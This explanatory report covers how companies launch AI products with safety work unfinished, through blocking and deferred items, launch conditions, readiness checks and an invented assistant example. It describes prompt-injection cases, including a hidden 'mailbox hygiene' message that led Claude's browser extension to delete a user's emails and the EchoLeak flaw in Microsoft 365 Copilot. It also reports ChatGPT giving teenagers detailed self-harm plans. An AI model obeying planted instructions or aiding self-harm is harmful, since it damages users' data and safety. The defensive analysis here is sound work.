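# Launching an AI product with safety work unfinished: launch conditions, readiness checks and deferred audits

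## What does it mean to launch an AI product on condition of unfinished safety work?

Companies often open an AI product to the public before finishing all the safety work they planned. This work can include a filter that blocks certain answers, a test of how easily an attacker can misuse the product, a team that responds to reports of harm, and an audit by outsiders. Each named piece of this work is a *safety item*. A company that launches with some items unfinished has to decide how far the launch may go until they are done.

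The habit of launching early comes from software start-ups. In *Minimum Viable Product* (2009), a post on his blog Startup Lessons Learned, the entrepreneur Eric Ries defined the minimum viable product as the version that lets a team collect "the maximum amount of validated learning about customers with the least effort". He added that the definition is not a formula. His company IMVU took six months to release its first version, yet he thought two weeks was far too long to spend on one feature that nobody turned out to want. In *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009), a talk recorded by Stanford eCorner, he told founders to expect a product about one-eighth as robust as they would like.

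A *minimum-viable launch* is the first release of a product with only the features and users it needs for people to find it useful and for the company to learn from it. Flaws are tolerable when they only annoy people, as when a page crashes and the customer tries again or leaves. But Ries's definition doesn't account for harm, so a start-up that applies it unchanged to an AI product has no particular reason to count a safety item among the things the first version needs.

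Whether delaying a launch would help depends on why the safety work is unfinished. Some work is simply late, and the launch date may not be movable. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in a book on how the company keeps its services running, describes a website for following Santa Claus around the world that had to be ready by Christmas Eve, whatever state the work was in.

Other items are missing from the plan because nobody had seen the problem. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on the alerts to parents that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT's version for teenagers. When a chat on a teenager's account turned to suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, the alert often came late or never came, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Teenagers were already using the product when these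 faults became public.

Some safety work can't be finished without real users. Anthropic wrote in *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, about its trial of a browser extension for its Claude models, that internal testing cannot reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the ways malicious content reaches them. Processes that have to hold up over months also need real use. A weekend rehearsal cannot show a company whether its crisis team will still answer promptly in week twenty. Delaying the launch does not finish this kind of work, although the argument for learning from release weakens as the number of users grows.

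### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

A company can hold a launch until all the safety work is done, unless some of that work needs real users. Anthropic took a large step in this direction in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

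A company can also launch a product fully and promise to finish the safety work later. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on the weapons information that ChatGPT gives teenagers, and said the new safeguards would begin to arrive over the next few weeks. Nothing in CNA's summary of the announcement indicates that teenagers' access depends on the safeguards arriving. A promise without such a condition restricts nobody's access, even if the work is delayed.

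In a *conditional launch*, a company limits the release to what its finished safety work supports. Anthropic's browser extension is a fairly clear example. The extension lets Claude click buttons and fill in forms on the user's behalf. This exposes Claude to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the AI system follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fake message about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking.

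Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new defences reduced the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that got the system to do what the attacker wanted, from 23.6% to 11.2%. The tests used a mode in which Claude asks for fewer confirmations than usual, so ordinary use may have been somewhat safer. Because some attacks still worked, Anthropic opened the extension to only 1,000 subscribers on 25 August 2025, looked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical, and said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before a wider release. It opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers on 24 November and to all paid plans on 18 December.

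This is Anthropic's own account, and it gives no figure for "much closer to zero". The notes on the two later openings mention months of testing but give no new attack success rate, though the first refers to a separate article on defences. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the extension met a fixed condition in November or the company had just become comfortable with it.

If a piece of safety work slips by two months, a company that finishes such work before launching will launch two months late. A company that launched on a promise to finish it later keeps serving all its users during the delay, while a company with a conditional launch stays at 1,000 users.

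### The sequence, once through

The company first lists every safety item, finished or not, and names a person answerable for each. It then sorts the unfinished items into two groups, which is the hard part and has its own rules. The company must finish and verify a *blocking item* before the launch or the next stage of the launch. It may finish a *deferred item* afterwards, by a stated date or before the product reaches a stated number of users.

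Next the company writes its *launch conditions*. Each one states what someone must show, who must show it, and for which version of the product. A *readiness check* is then a review that verifies from evidence that the product meets the conditions. Google gave a job much like this review to a small team of launch engineers from outside the product's own team. They worked from a checklist in which each question led to an action. For example, if a user could abuse the service, the team had to limit how many requests one user can make. The engineers then signed off on launches that they judged safe. Google's checklist is mostly about crashes and overload, so its form works well for AI harms but only part of its content applies.

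The decision comes at the *launch gate*, where a launch stops unless it has met its conditions. A *waiver* is a recorded decision to launch despite an unmet condition. Google's launch engineers had a related duty to tell the others involved what sort of failure to expect, and how likely it was, whenever a team cut corners to ship sooner.

If the company decides to launch, it opens the product to a limited group. A *user cap* is an enforced limit on how many people can use the product until it meets a further condition. Google has long capped users through invitations and daily sign-up limits, mainly to protect its servers. While a piece of safety work is unfinished, the company can add an *interim safeguard*, a temporary measure that lowers the risk. Anthropic blocked its extension from whole categories of website, including financial services, while it was still building and testing classifiers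 (programs that flag suspicious content).

The company then widens the launch or withdraws it. Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter on how its reliability engineers work with product teams, treats limited availability as a separate stage between development and general release. During this stage, the teams are still learning how the service fails, and they can still pull a product that misses its reliability target. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar process for the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers reassess the risk after each new protective measure, and if it remains unacceptable, they add more measures, halt the deployment or recall the model. Each widening is therefore another launch, with its own conditions and readiness check.

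### A model's release and a product's launch

A *model* is the trained system that produces text or chooses actions. A *product* is what people use, and it includes a model, its instructions, tools, memory, filters and support staff, and the rules on who may sign up. A developer *releases* a model when it lets others use it or build on it. A company *launches* a product when it opens that product to users. The two can coincide, and Ziosi and colleagues include standalone models, applications and services in their discussion of deployment decisions. But one model can underlie a homework helper, a companion app and a browser agent, which pose largely different dangers.

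The browser extension shows how a product can create risks that a plain chat window lacks. Anthropic's testers hid instructions in form fields invisible to human visitors, in web addresses and in the titles of browser tabs. They could not have tested attacks through browser tabs if they had examined Claude only in a chat window. On a set of four such attack types, the success rate fell from 35.7% before the new defences to 0% after them. That result is encouraging but not much more, because the set was small, the attacks were already known, and attacks in the broader tests still succeeded 11.2% of the time.

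A change to the product can invalidate an earlier approval. If a chatbot is given web access, for example, its earlier tests for hidden instructions don't cover the web pages it can now read. Google defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change, and by that definition it has sometimes launched 70 times in a week. Nobody could run a full safety review for each launch, and Google came to use a much shorter checklist for low-risk changes. The broad definition is still useful because it means someone has to check which earlier approvals a change affects.

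New users can have the same effect without any new code. In 2025 researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT for advice. It typically warned them, then gave detailed plans for drug use, calorie-restricted diets or self-injury (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). A company that based its approval on tests with adults would know very little about how its product handles such conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, with tighter restrictions on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chat.

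Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. In a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, they say release criteria should depend on how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its setting is and what it can do. They also say approval should not be a one-time decision. This is expert agreement about good practice, and they call their findings on agents exploratory. Nobody has measured how many incidents such criteria would prevent.

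Models and products also differ in what a company can take back. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can shut it down the same day, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get them back. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. At the last step of the sequence, widen or withdraw, the developer can then no longer withdraw the model. Any item whose failure the developer could not accept therefore has to come before the release.

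### An invented assistant with six unfinished items

The following discussion uses an invented example, in which a small company has built a chat assistant that remembers earlier conversations and can read web pages. The company did not train the underlying model and pays a larger developer for access to it. The assistant will open to 5,000 invited users, and the number of users will then double every six weeks.

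The growth matters because it increases *exposure*, the amount of use during which harm could occur. Exposure is measured here in user-weeks, each being one person using the product for one week. The first six weeks, with 5,000 users, bring 5,000 × 6 = 30,000 user-weeks, and the next six, with 10,000 users, bring 60,000. A safety item that stays unfinished through both periods therefore leaves twice as much use unprotected in the second as in the first.

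Six safety items are unfinished as the launch date approaches.

| Safety item | What has to work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to users in crisis | The assistant answers safely when someone writes about suicide or self-harm, and trained staff take over serious cases | The staff have never handled a real case |
| Estimating age | The assistant recognises users who are probably under 18 and gives them a restricted version | Nobody knows how often it misjudges real users |
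| Resisting instructions hidden in web pages | The assistant reads a page without obeying commands that an attacker has planted there | Some test attacks still succeed |
| Deleting stored conversations on request | A deleted conversation disappears from the assistant's memory and from every other copy | Backup copies survive |
| A tested off switch with staff on call | Someone can shut down the assistant, or a single feature, at any hour | Nobody has tried the switch, and nobody covers the nights |
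| An independent audit | A body that neither built the product nor answers to those who did examines it against stated criteria | No auditor has begun |

The larger developer's approval of its model does not settle any of these. It helps most with hidden instructions, since a well-trained model resists more of them, but the outcome also depends on which pages the assistant is allowed to open and what it is allowed to do after reading them. The other five depend mainly on the company's own staff, records and users.

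Four of the six items would be on almost any consumer chatbot's list. This list also includes hidden instructions because the assistant reads the web, and deletion is harder than usual because the assistant has a memory. The company chose both features and could leave either out of the first version.

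## Which unfinished safety items must block the launch, and how is the condition written?

When a launch date is close, the easiest way to deal with an unfinished safety item is to label it deferred. Doing so causes no problems that day, and the people sorting the items usually want to launch on time. A company should therefore agree on its tests for what blocks the launch before it considers the date, and write down the reason for each answer. Six tests cover most cases, but they are rules of thumb, and careful people can still disagree about the results.

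### Six tests for an unfinished item

The company starts with severity, the worst harm that could plausibly follow if it launched without the item. The harm must be plausible because someone with enough imagination can link almost any chatbot fault to a death, and a list on which everything blocks the launch helps nobody decide. Writing down the steps from the fault to the harm helps the company judge this. If the invented assistant mishandles a message about suicide at night, when no staff are on duty, very few steps separate the fault from the harm. If a deleted conversation survives in a backup, somebody still has to break into the backup, find the conversation and use it against the person who wrote it.

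The company then asks whether it could undo the harm. It can refund a customer it charged twice, but it can't take back a conversation that the assistant leaked to a stranger. Severity and irreversibility often go together, but not always. Losing a month of a user's saved work is serious, but the company can restore the work from a good backup. A leaked remark about a colleague may be minor even though the company can't undo the leak.

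The first users' risk of encountering the harm depends on whom the company invites. If it invites only adults whose ages it has checked, there are almost no children for its age estimator to mistake for adults. People easily overestimate this protection, because invitees may forward their invitations and a parent may hand the phone to a child. The protection lasts only as long as the company enforces the restriction.

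The company has to compare how long it would take to notice a failure and act with how long the harm would take to happen. A crash shows up within minutes. But if an instruction hidden in a web page makes the assistant copy part of a user's stored conversations into a web address, the user may still see a normal answer.

The parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen version are an example. Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados* reports that Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on about a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert went out. Alerts worked only on accounts with several weeks of such conversations. OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice. If the testers are right, the alerts come too late for a teenager who is in danger in the first week.

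An unfinished item may not have to block the launch if an interim safeguard interrupts the same route to harm and doesn't depend on that item. For example, limiting the assistant to a short list of approved websites protects against hidden instructions, at least as long as attackers can't write on those sites. A notice telling users to be careful does very little. The company must also be able to maintain the safeguard for as long as the item might take to finish, which rules out plans such as having the founders read every flagged conversation for six months.

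The remaining test is whether the company can get the evidence before launch. It can try the off switch beforehand, but only real use will show whether the crisis team can keep up its work over time. In such cases it makes sense to split the item, so that the part the company can demonstrate blocks the launch and the part that needs real use gets a due date after launch. If the potential harm is severe and the company can demonstrate nothing in advance, it should leave the feature out or offer it only to people whom that harm cannot affect.

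Together, these tests mean that an unfinished item blocks the launch when the harm is severe, the company can't undo it, and the first users could encounter it, unless a tested interim safeguard removes the danger. An item can be finished after launch if the company would notice a failure and correct it before it did much damage. Many items fall between these two cases, and the decision then usually depends on how quickly the company would notice a failure.

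### Why convenience comes last

The six tests don't include the cost of a delay. That cost is real, but it shouldn't influence how a severe and irreversible harm is sorted, because fixing a fault late can't undo that kind of harm as it might undo others.

Suppose a fault harms one user in a thousand each week, and the company takes ten weeks to fix it. With 5,000 users for the first six weeks and 10,000 for the next four, it harms 30 people and then 40 more. If the fault causes wrong charges, the company can mostly undo the harm by refunding all 70 people. But if it leaks conversations, fixing it only prevents further leaks and doesn't help the people already harmed.

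The company also hears more about the problems a delay causes than about the harm an early launch could do. Its staff hear about the delay every day from investors, the sales team and each other. The people whom an early launch would hurt aren't part of those conversations, and some of them will never report what happened. A team that decides based only on what it hears will tend to launch too soon.

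Delaying a launch can also hurt people, because someone who would have got good advice from the assistant in March doesn't get it until May. This is a strong argument for releasing a medicine that treats an otherwise untreatable disease, but a weak one for releasing another chat assistant in a market that already has several. A start-up can also run out of money while it waits, which is irreversible. But it can usually shrink the launch instead of reclassifying the unfinished safety item. For instance, the assistant can launch on time without web access, so that hidden instructions in web pages can't reach it.

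### Findings before and after start-up

Nuclear and chemical plants have to sort unfinished work in much the same way, and two sets of US rules cover it.

The first applies to US Department of Energy facilities, most of which are run by contractors. Before a contractor may start or restart one of the more hazardous nuclear facilities, a team reviews whether it is ready and lists the problems it finds, called *findings*. The department's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order approved on 5 August 2026, requires the contractor to satisfactorily resolve every *prestart finding* before start-up. A *post-start finding* may stay open, but the responsible official may approve the start-up only when each open finding has an approved correction plan and any compensatory measures it needs are in place. In this report's terms, a deferred item needs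 a plan and, where the risk requires one, an interim safeguard that already works on launch day.

The order also lets a contractor divide a start-up into segments, such as receiving, storing and loading fuel, and have each reviewed separately, which is close to a staged launch. The previous version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), covered three hazard categories, but the current one covers only categories 1 and 2, where an accident could do the most damage.

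The U.S. Department of Energy's *Prestart and Post-Start Determination Criteria for Operational Readiness Reviews* helps reviewers decide which list a finding belongs on. It is an optional checklist in a handbook numbered as a 1996 document. It opens with ten screening questions, and a single "yes" sends the finding on to a closer evaluation of its impact. Some questions are predictable, such as whether the issue involves a safety system. Others would improve an AI company's list, such as whether a fault in something unrelated to safety could damage something safety-related, whether the issue has recurred often enough to suggest that earlier fixes didn't work, and whether it involves a previously unknown risk.

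The first question in the impact evaluation is then whether the fault could prevent a safe shutdown or cause the loss of essential monitoring. The same reasoning applies to AI products, because a company that can neither see what its product is doing nor turn it off can't rely on catching other problems in time. Cost and schedule don't appear in any of the ten screening questions.

The US workplace-safety rule on highly hazardous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119, puts the review in the employer's own hands. The employer must carry out a pre-startup safety review before it lets such chemicals into a new process, or into one it has changed enough to require new safety information. The review has to confirm that

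- construction and equipment match the design;
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place;
- every employee who will operate the process has finished training;
- for a new plant, somebody has analysed the hazards and the employer has resolved or implemented the recommendations.

The provision on these reviews lists no findings that can wait until after start-up, so it is stricter in form than the nuclear order. However, the employer judges its own work.

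Both precedents fit AI products only in part. A finding at a plant can often be closed definitively, for example when an operator finishes her training. Many AI findings are rates, such as the 11.2% attack success rate of Anthropic's browser extension, and these can't be called open or closed until someone sets a threshold. The danger at a chemical plant also begins at a clear moment, when the chemicals enter the pipes. Much of a chatbot's danger arrives with its users, whose number grows every week. The risk from a deferred item therefore grows too, while the risk from a post-start finding at a plant with a fixed capacity stays roughly the same.

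Under the nuclear order, a contractor can't start a facility without a memorandum from the approving official. That official is sometimes a senior employee of the contractor, though the Department must still agree to the review plan. A company launching a chatbot often judges its own work, as the employer does under the chemical rule, but it also writes its own conditions and grants its own waivers. The two-list method is still worth copying because it makes a company decide openly which problems it is willing to launch with.

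### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT stalled with a safety item unfinished. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI would roll out age-gating more fully before relaxing its restrictions. He promised the feature for December, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its precautions to those for R-rated films, Fortune (2025) reported.

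Adult mode did not arrive in December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters to expect it in the first quarter of 2026. The company was in the early stages of testing its age prediction and wanted to improve it before launch, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. Age prediction estimates whether a person is under 18 from their behaviour in ChatGPT. This first delay may have had another reason. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* mentions a December "code red" memo in which Altman reportedly told teams to concentrate on the core product until the first quarter.

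In January 2026 OpenAI rolled out age prediction worldwide. That month it also briefed its wellbeing advisory council on adult mode, and the council objected unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. The advisers expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to gain access. OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead.

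In early March OpenAI postponed the feature again, this time without a date. Later that month it told the Financial Times that the project was on hold.

The figure that most of the coverage repeated, that age prediction classed about 12% of minors as adults, also comes from The Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* credits the Journal and says the rate applied "at one point". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same number and source without that qualification. Both articles retell one report, so they don't confirm each other.

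At a 12% error rate, the system would treat about 12 million teenagers as adults, based on Engadget's figure of around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week. Not all of them would have reached erotic chats. Many wouldn't have looked for them, and the feature would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18, according to Business Today (2026). The retellings don't explain how OpenAI tested the system or whether it had improved by March. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

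Business Today, citing the Financial Times, reports a second figure, an error rate above 10%. This doesn't clearly support the 12%, because Business Today doesn't specify whether the rate counts only minors classed as adults or also the very different mistake of classing adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult users who had been put in teen mode and worried that correcting the mistake would mean giving up their privacy.

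An OpenAI spokesperson explained the March delay by saying the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as intelligence and personalisation. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) accepted this explanation and saw no sign that the team had run into obstacles. The longer statement in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* also says that "getting the experience right will take more time", which is too vague to identify a cause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also cited internal concerns and technical challenges.

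Some press accounts of the hold later that month put more weight on safety. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) describes worries about safety measures among investors and OpenAI's teams. Some of the investors had seen xAI's chatbot Grok produce illegal sexual images of children. Business Today adds that OpenAI had trouble both training models to write erotica after training them to avoid it and filtering illegal material out of the data. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* instead presents the hold mainly as part of a turn towards business products, in the same period that OpenAI dropped its video app Sora.

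The two accounts can both be true, because unfinished safety work makes a feature more expensive, which lowers its priority. OpenAI's later statement also moved closer to the press's version. According to an AFP story in Inquirer, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any product decision. That is at least partly a safety reason. Still, the company was cutting side projects that month, and it might have cut this one even with perfect age prediction.

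On 6 September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. The legal risk has since grown. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

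The most useful detail for anyone writing launch conditions is that OpenAI didn't say, in any of the reported statements, how accurate age prediction had to be. In October 2025 it gave a launch date, and in December it gave a quarter, both times tying the feature to better age-gating. Without a stated accuracy requirement, nobody outside the company could tell whether the system had failed a condition when the 12% figure came out, and OpenAI could answer with "industry standards" without giving a number. It may well have had an internal threshold, but if so, the public couldn't hold the company to it.

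### Writing a condition that can fail

Many launch lists include conditions like "Age checks work well." That condition can't fail, because anyone who wants to launch can always find a sense in which the checks work well. A usable condition has seven parts, shown below for the invented assistant, whose company plans to invite its first 10,000 users, check each user's age, and then let anyone sign up.

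| Part | The age condition, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Item | The estimator that gives users who are probably under 18 the restricted version |
| Owner | The head of youth safety, by name |
| Evidence | A test with 1,000 volunteers aged 13 to 17, whose parents have agreed, and 1,000 adults, each after one day of ordinary use |
| Threshold | The estimator classes at most 20 of the minors as adults and at most 100 of the adults as minors |
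| Version and users | The first public version of the assistant, with the model and estimator used in the test, for English-speaking users who sign up without an invitation |
| Expiry | 90 days after the test, or as soon as the model or the estimator changes |
| If missed | Sign-up stays closed, and the company admits only invited users whose age it has checked |

The threshold needs two limits, one on minors classed as adults and one on adults classed as minors, because reducing one mistake increases the other. An age estimator produces something like a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats a person as an adult. If it raises that cut-off, it classes fewer minors as adults but puts more adults in the restricted version. If the threshold limited only the first mistake, the team could pass by classing every user as a minor.

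A condition that gives a maximum error rate but not the number of minors tested is much weaker than it appears, because a small test is easier to pass by luck. Suppose the company wants an error rate of at most 2%, but the estimator's true error rate is 3%. With 1,000 minors and a limit of 20 mistakes, it would pass only about 3% of the time. With 100 minors and a limit of two mistakes, also 2%, it would pass about 42% of the time. Repeated attempts also weaken the condition, since each gives the estimator another chance to pass by luck. The company should record every attempt and recruit new volunteers for each.

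The 2% limit is a judgement, and the company should base it on how many minors would get the adult version and what they would see there. If 10,000 people join once sign-up opens and one in ten is under 18, there will be 1,000 minors among them. At 2%, about 20 of them would get the adult version, compared with about 120 at the 12% reported for ChatGPT. Twenty may be tolerable for an assistant that mostly helps with homework and recipes, but if the assistant writes erotica, the company may need a lower limit or a second check, such as an identity document.

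The company has to set and date the threshold before anyone sees the results. People who have just read that the rate is 4% can easily explain why 5% was always reasonable. They can do this without being dishonest, because the launch is close, the team has worked hard, and 4% is better than last month. The company can still change its mind later, but the recorded date makes the change visible, and launching despite a missed threshold then requires a waiver with somebody's name on it.

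The evidence also has to resemble real use. According to OpenAI's help page, its age predictions can change over time, and an account may move from the adult version to the teen version. The company therefore has to choose when to count the mistakes. An estimator that needs a month of conversation may look accurate at the end of the month but still have given a 14-year-old the adult version for four weeks. Common Sense Media found a similar problem when it tested ChatGPT. According to Clubic, accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version over several days, even after the testers had told ChatGPT the user's real age. In the rewritten condition, the company counts mistakes after one day, and some of the teenage volunteers should register as adults, because many teenagers will.

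The version needs to be specified carefully when the company doesn't control the whole product. The assistant runs on a larger developer's model, which that developer may update without asking. The age estimator reads users' replies to the model, so a new model that writes differently could change the estimator's accuracy. The expiry date covers slower changes, such as new slang or a trick for passing as an adult that spreads through a school.

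Finally, the condition has to state what happens if the company doesn't meet it. Otherwise, the discussion starts in the week of the launch, when delay is most expensive. The consequence can be milder than cancelling the launch. Here, the invitation list stays closed to strangers, which the company can accept for months.

When a launch condition is precise, a team can tune its product to the test. For example, an estimator that has learnt to recognise 1,000 volunteers from two schools may do badly elsewhere. It helps to test on new volunteers and to keep the test data away from the people who build the estimator. A vague condition would avoid the problem only because it sets no specific test.

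### The assistant's six items, sorted

The table applies the tests to the invented company's six unfinished items. It lists each condition in short form, with its main evidence, its threshold and what happens if the company misses it. The full record would add an owner, a version and an expiry date. All the numbers are invented.

| Safety item | Sorted as | What decides it | Condition in one line |
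|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to users in crisis | Blocking | A death is irreversible, and some of the first 5,000 users may be in crisis | No reply in 300 test conversations encourages self-harm, and staff take over within ten minutes in 20 surprise drills; otherwise no launch |
| Estimating age | Deferred to 10,000 users | The company has checked every invited user's age | At most 20 of 1,000 minors pass as adults, and at most 100 of 1,000 adults as minors; otherwise sign-up stays closed |
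| Resisting instructions hidden in web pages | Blocking | A leak is irreversible, and the user might never notice it | No attack out of 500 gets stored conversations out, and at most ten change what the assistant does; otherwise it launches without web access |
| Deleting stored conversations on request | Deferred to day 30 | The company can still erase the surviving copies | A search of every backup for 50 deleted test conversations finds none; otherwise the company switches memory off |
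| A tested off switch with staff on call | Blocking | The company needs it to contain every other failure | Staff shut down the assistant, and each feature separately, within 15 minutes in three surprise drills, one of them at night; otherwise no launch |
| An independent audit | Deferred to 40,000 users | The first group is small, and the company's own tests cover the worst harms | The auditor signs a contract before launch and delivers its report before the assistant has 40,000 users; otherwise growth stops there |

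The off switch is the clearest case for blocking the launch. The company can gather the evidence in a few nights, so it has no good reason to wait. Two of the three deferrals in the table also assume that it can shut off a feature or stop admitting users when necessary.

The crisis item is harder because only part of it can block the launch. If one user in a thousand writes about suicide each week, the company will have about five such conversations in its first week. It can test the assistant's replies and rehearse the handover to staff before launch, but it can't show in advance that staff will keep meeting the ten-minute limit. So it also needs a deferred item, such as a surprise drill every month for the first six months, with a halt to new invitations if staff miss the limit twice.

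The assistant will probably fail the condition on hidden instructions. Ten successful attacks out of 500 is 2%, and 11.2% of attacks on Anthropic's extension still succeeded after the new defences, which would be 56 out of 500. The comparison is rough, because the attacks differ and the assistant can do less than a browser agent that clicks and types. But the company should expect to launch without web access and tell its invited users so before they sign up. It might later give the assistant access to a short list of approved sites, with a new condition for that version.

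Some people would reasonably make the deletion item block the launch, because users who delete a conversation believe it is gone. The company can justify keeping copies in backups for 30 days only if it tells users so plainly, encrypts the backups and lets almost nobody open them. Where the law sets a shorter deadline, the company has to meet it. Deferring the item also stops being justified if an attacker gets into the backups on day 12, because the company can then no longer erase every copy.

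## What should a readiness check verify?

A launch condition is only useful if somebody checks whether the product meets it. The company does this in the readiness check, which is easy to do badly. The reviewer needs to see what the product does, but in the last week before a launch, a team mostly has descriptions of it, such as a design document, a closed ticket or slides from last month's test.

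### Google's launch reviews

Software companies have run checks like this for about two decades. In Google's early years, its engineering staff doubled annually, and new teams risked repeating the launch mistakes of older ones. A few experienced engineers volunteered to advise them, and their reviews became common in the days or weeks before a launch. In 2004 Google gave the work to a full-time team, the launch coordination engineers. Over three and a half years, the team averaged five people and handled more than 1,500 launches. New recruits needed about six months of training because the reasons behind the checklist's simple questions were complex.

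Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist* from about 2005 is a page of short reminders, with two lines on security. Reviewers ask what happens when a machine or the network between two data centres fails, how the team would restore lost data, and whether the launch falls on a Monday or a Friday. Other entries include "Monitoring the monitoring" and a reminder that teams should not crash the mail servers by sending themselves email alerts.

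Checklists like this tend to grow. One team once needed a vice president's approval to add a question. The launch engineers later replaced that requirement with two rules. Each question's importance had to be substantiated, ideally by a previous launch disaster, and each instruction had to be concrete and practical. The first rule makes sense for outages, which a company can usually survive and learn from. It suits AI products less well, because a company shouldn't need a death among its own users before it asks about crisis responses. The company can learn from other companies' disasters and from near misses in its own tests.

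*Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) reports that the team later turned the checklist into a self-service tool, which other teams at the company reused. Automation made the check easier to complete. This matters because, in the launch engineers' experience, engineers tend to sidestep a process they find too burdensome or not useful enough, especially when they are rushing to finish. Google gives no figures for how often this happened, but the claim is plausible.

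Google's main remedy was a short checklist for low-risk launches, such as a feature that needed no new server programs and added less than 10% to traffic. By 2008, low-risk launches made up 30% of reviews. Even so, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google "had become a legend".

An AI company can copy the short route, but not Google's definition of low risk. Rewording the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation requires no new server program and adds no traffic, but it could change how the chatbot answers someone who is suicidal. A better definition would be a change that can't affect the result of any blocking item's test. Few changes to a chatbot's model or instructions would qualify, but many changes to its colours, menus and billing would.

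### What counts as evidence

The check first verifies that the safeguard exists in the version the company is about to launch. The reviewer signs in with an ordinary user's account and triggers the safeguard. A demonstration on an engineer's account isn't enough, because companies often ship new code switched off and then turn it on for some accounts at a time, so a filter can work for staff and be off for everyone else. A configuration that works in a test copy may also fail to carry over to the live service. *Creating a Production Launch Plan* (Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito, 2019) recommends putting all the code into the live system before launch day, so that the team can test it there and launch with only a small change of settings.

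A readiness check should verify that each safeguard is hard to bypass, as well as present. The best evidence is the attack success rate achieved by testers who know how the safeguard works and have time to adapt to it. A good score on test questions that aren't designed to bypass the safeguard shows very little. A low success rate for familiar attacks shows somewhat more, but a product can stop all of those and still fail against others, as Anthropic's browser extension did.

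The testers also need to attack the whole product. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on AI agents, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that single answers aren't enough to judge such systems. They cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email from an attacker could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A reviewer who only read the assistant's answers to test questions would probably have missed the flaw. The survey recommends that release decisions also draw on records of how the system reached its result, including how often it broke a constraint along the way and how complete its logs are.

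The company then has to show that it would notice a failure. The reviewer causes one on purpose, for instance by planting a reply that the filter should have stopped, and checks whether an alert reaches a person. This test is needed because a dashboard with no alerts looks the same whether the system is working or the alarm is broken. If Common Sense Media's testers were right, parents who relied on ChatGPT's alerts had this problem, since hearing nothing could mean that their child was fine or that the alert had failed.

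Monitoring can also make a failure worse. Google describes a service that wrote a detailed log entry whenever a system behind it returned an error. Writing the entry took more computing than handling a normal request. Under heavy load the errors multiplied, and the logging slowed the service further until it stopped. The alarms are therefore worth testing at a busy hour as well as a quiet one.

A readiness check should test the off switch with a timed drill on the live product. An untested button on an administrator's page is weak evidence that staff can turn the product off, and so is a written procedure that nobody has followed. Google built several such switches into its Santa Claus website and called them "Make-children-cry switches", so staff knew what effect pressing one would have.

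Rollback, which means returning to the previous version, is harder than it sounds. Warner and colleagues give the example of a phone app that converts its stored data to a new format. The old version can't read that data unless the team has kept a way to convert it back. The invented assistant's memory could have the same problem, and an older version might ignore a note that the user had asked it to forget something. The older version may also lack the newest safeguard, so rolling back to fix one danger would restore another. The reviewer should roll the product back, test the safeguards again, and roll it forward.

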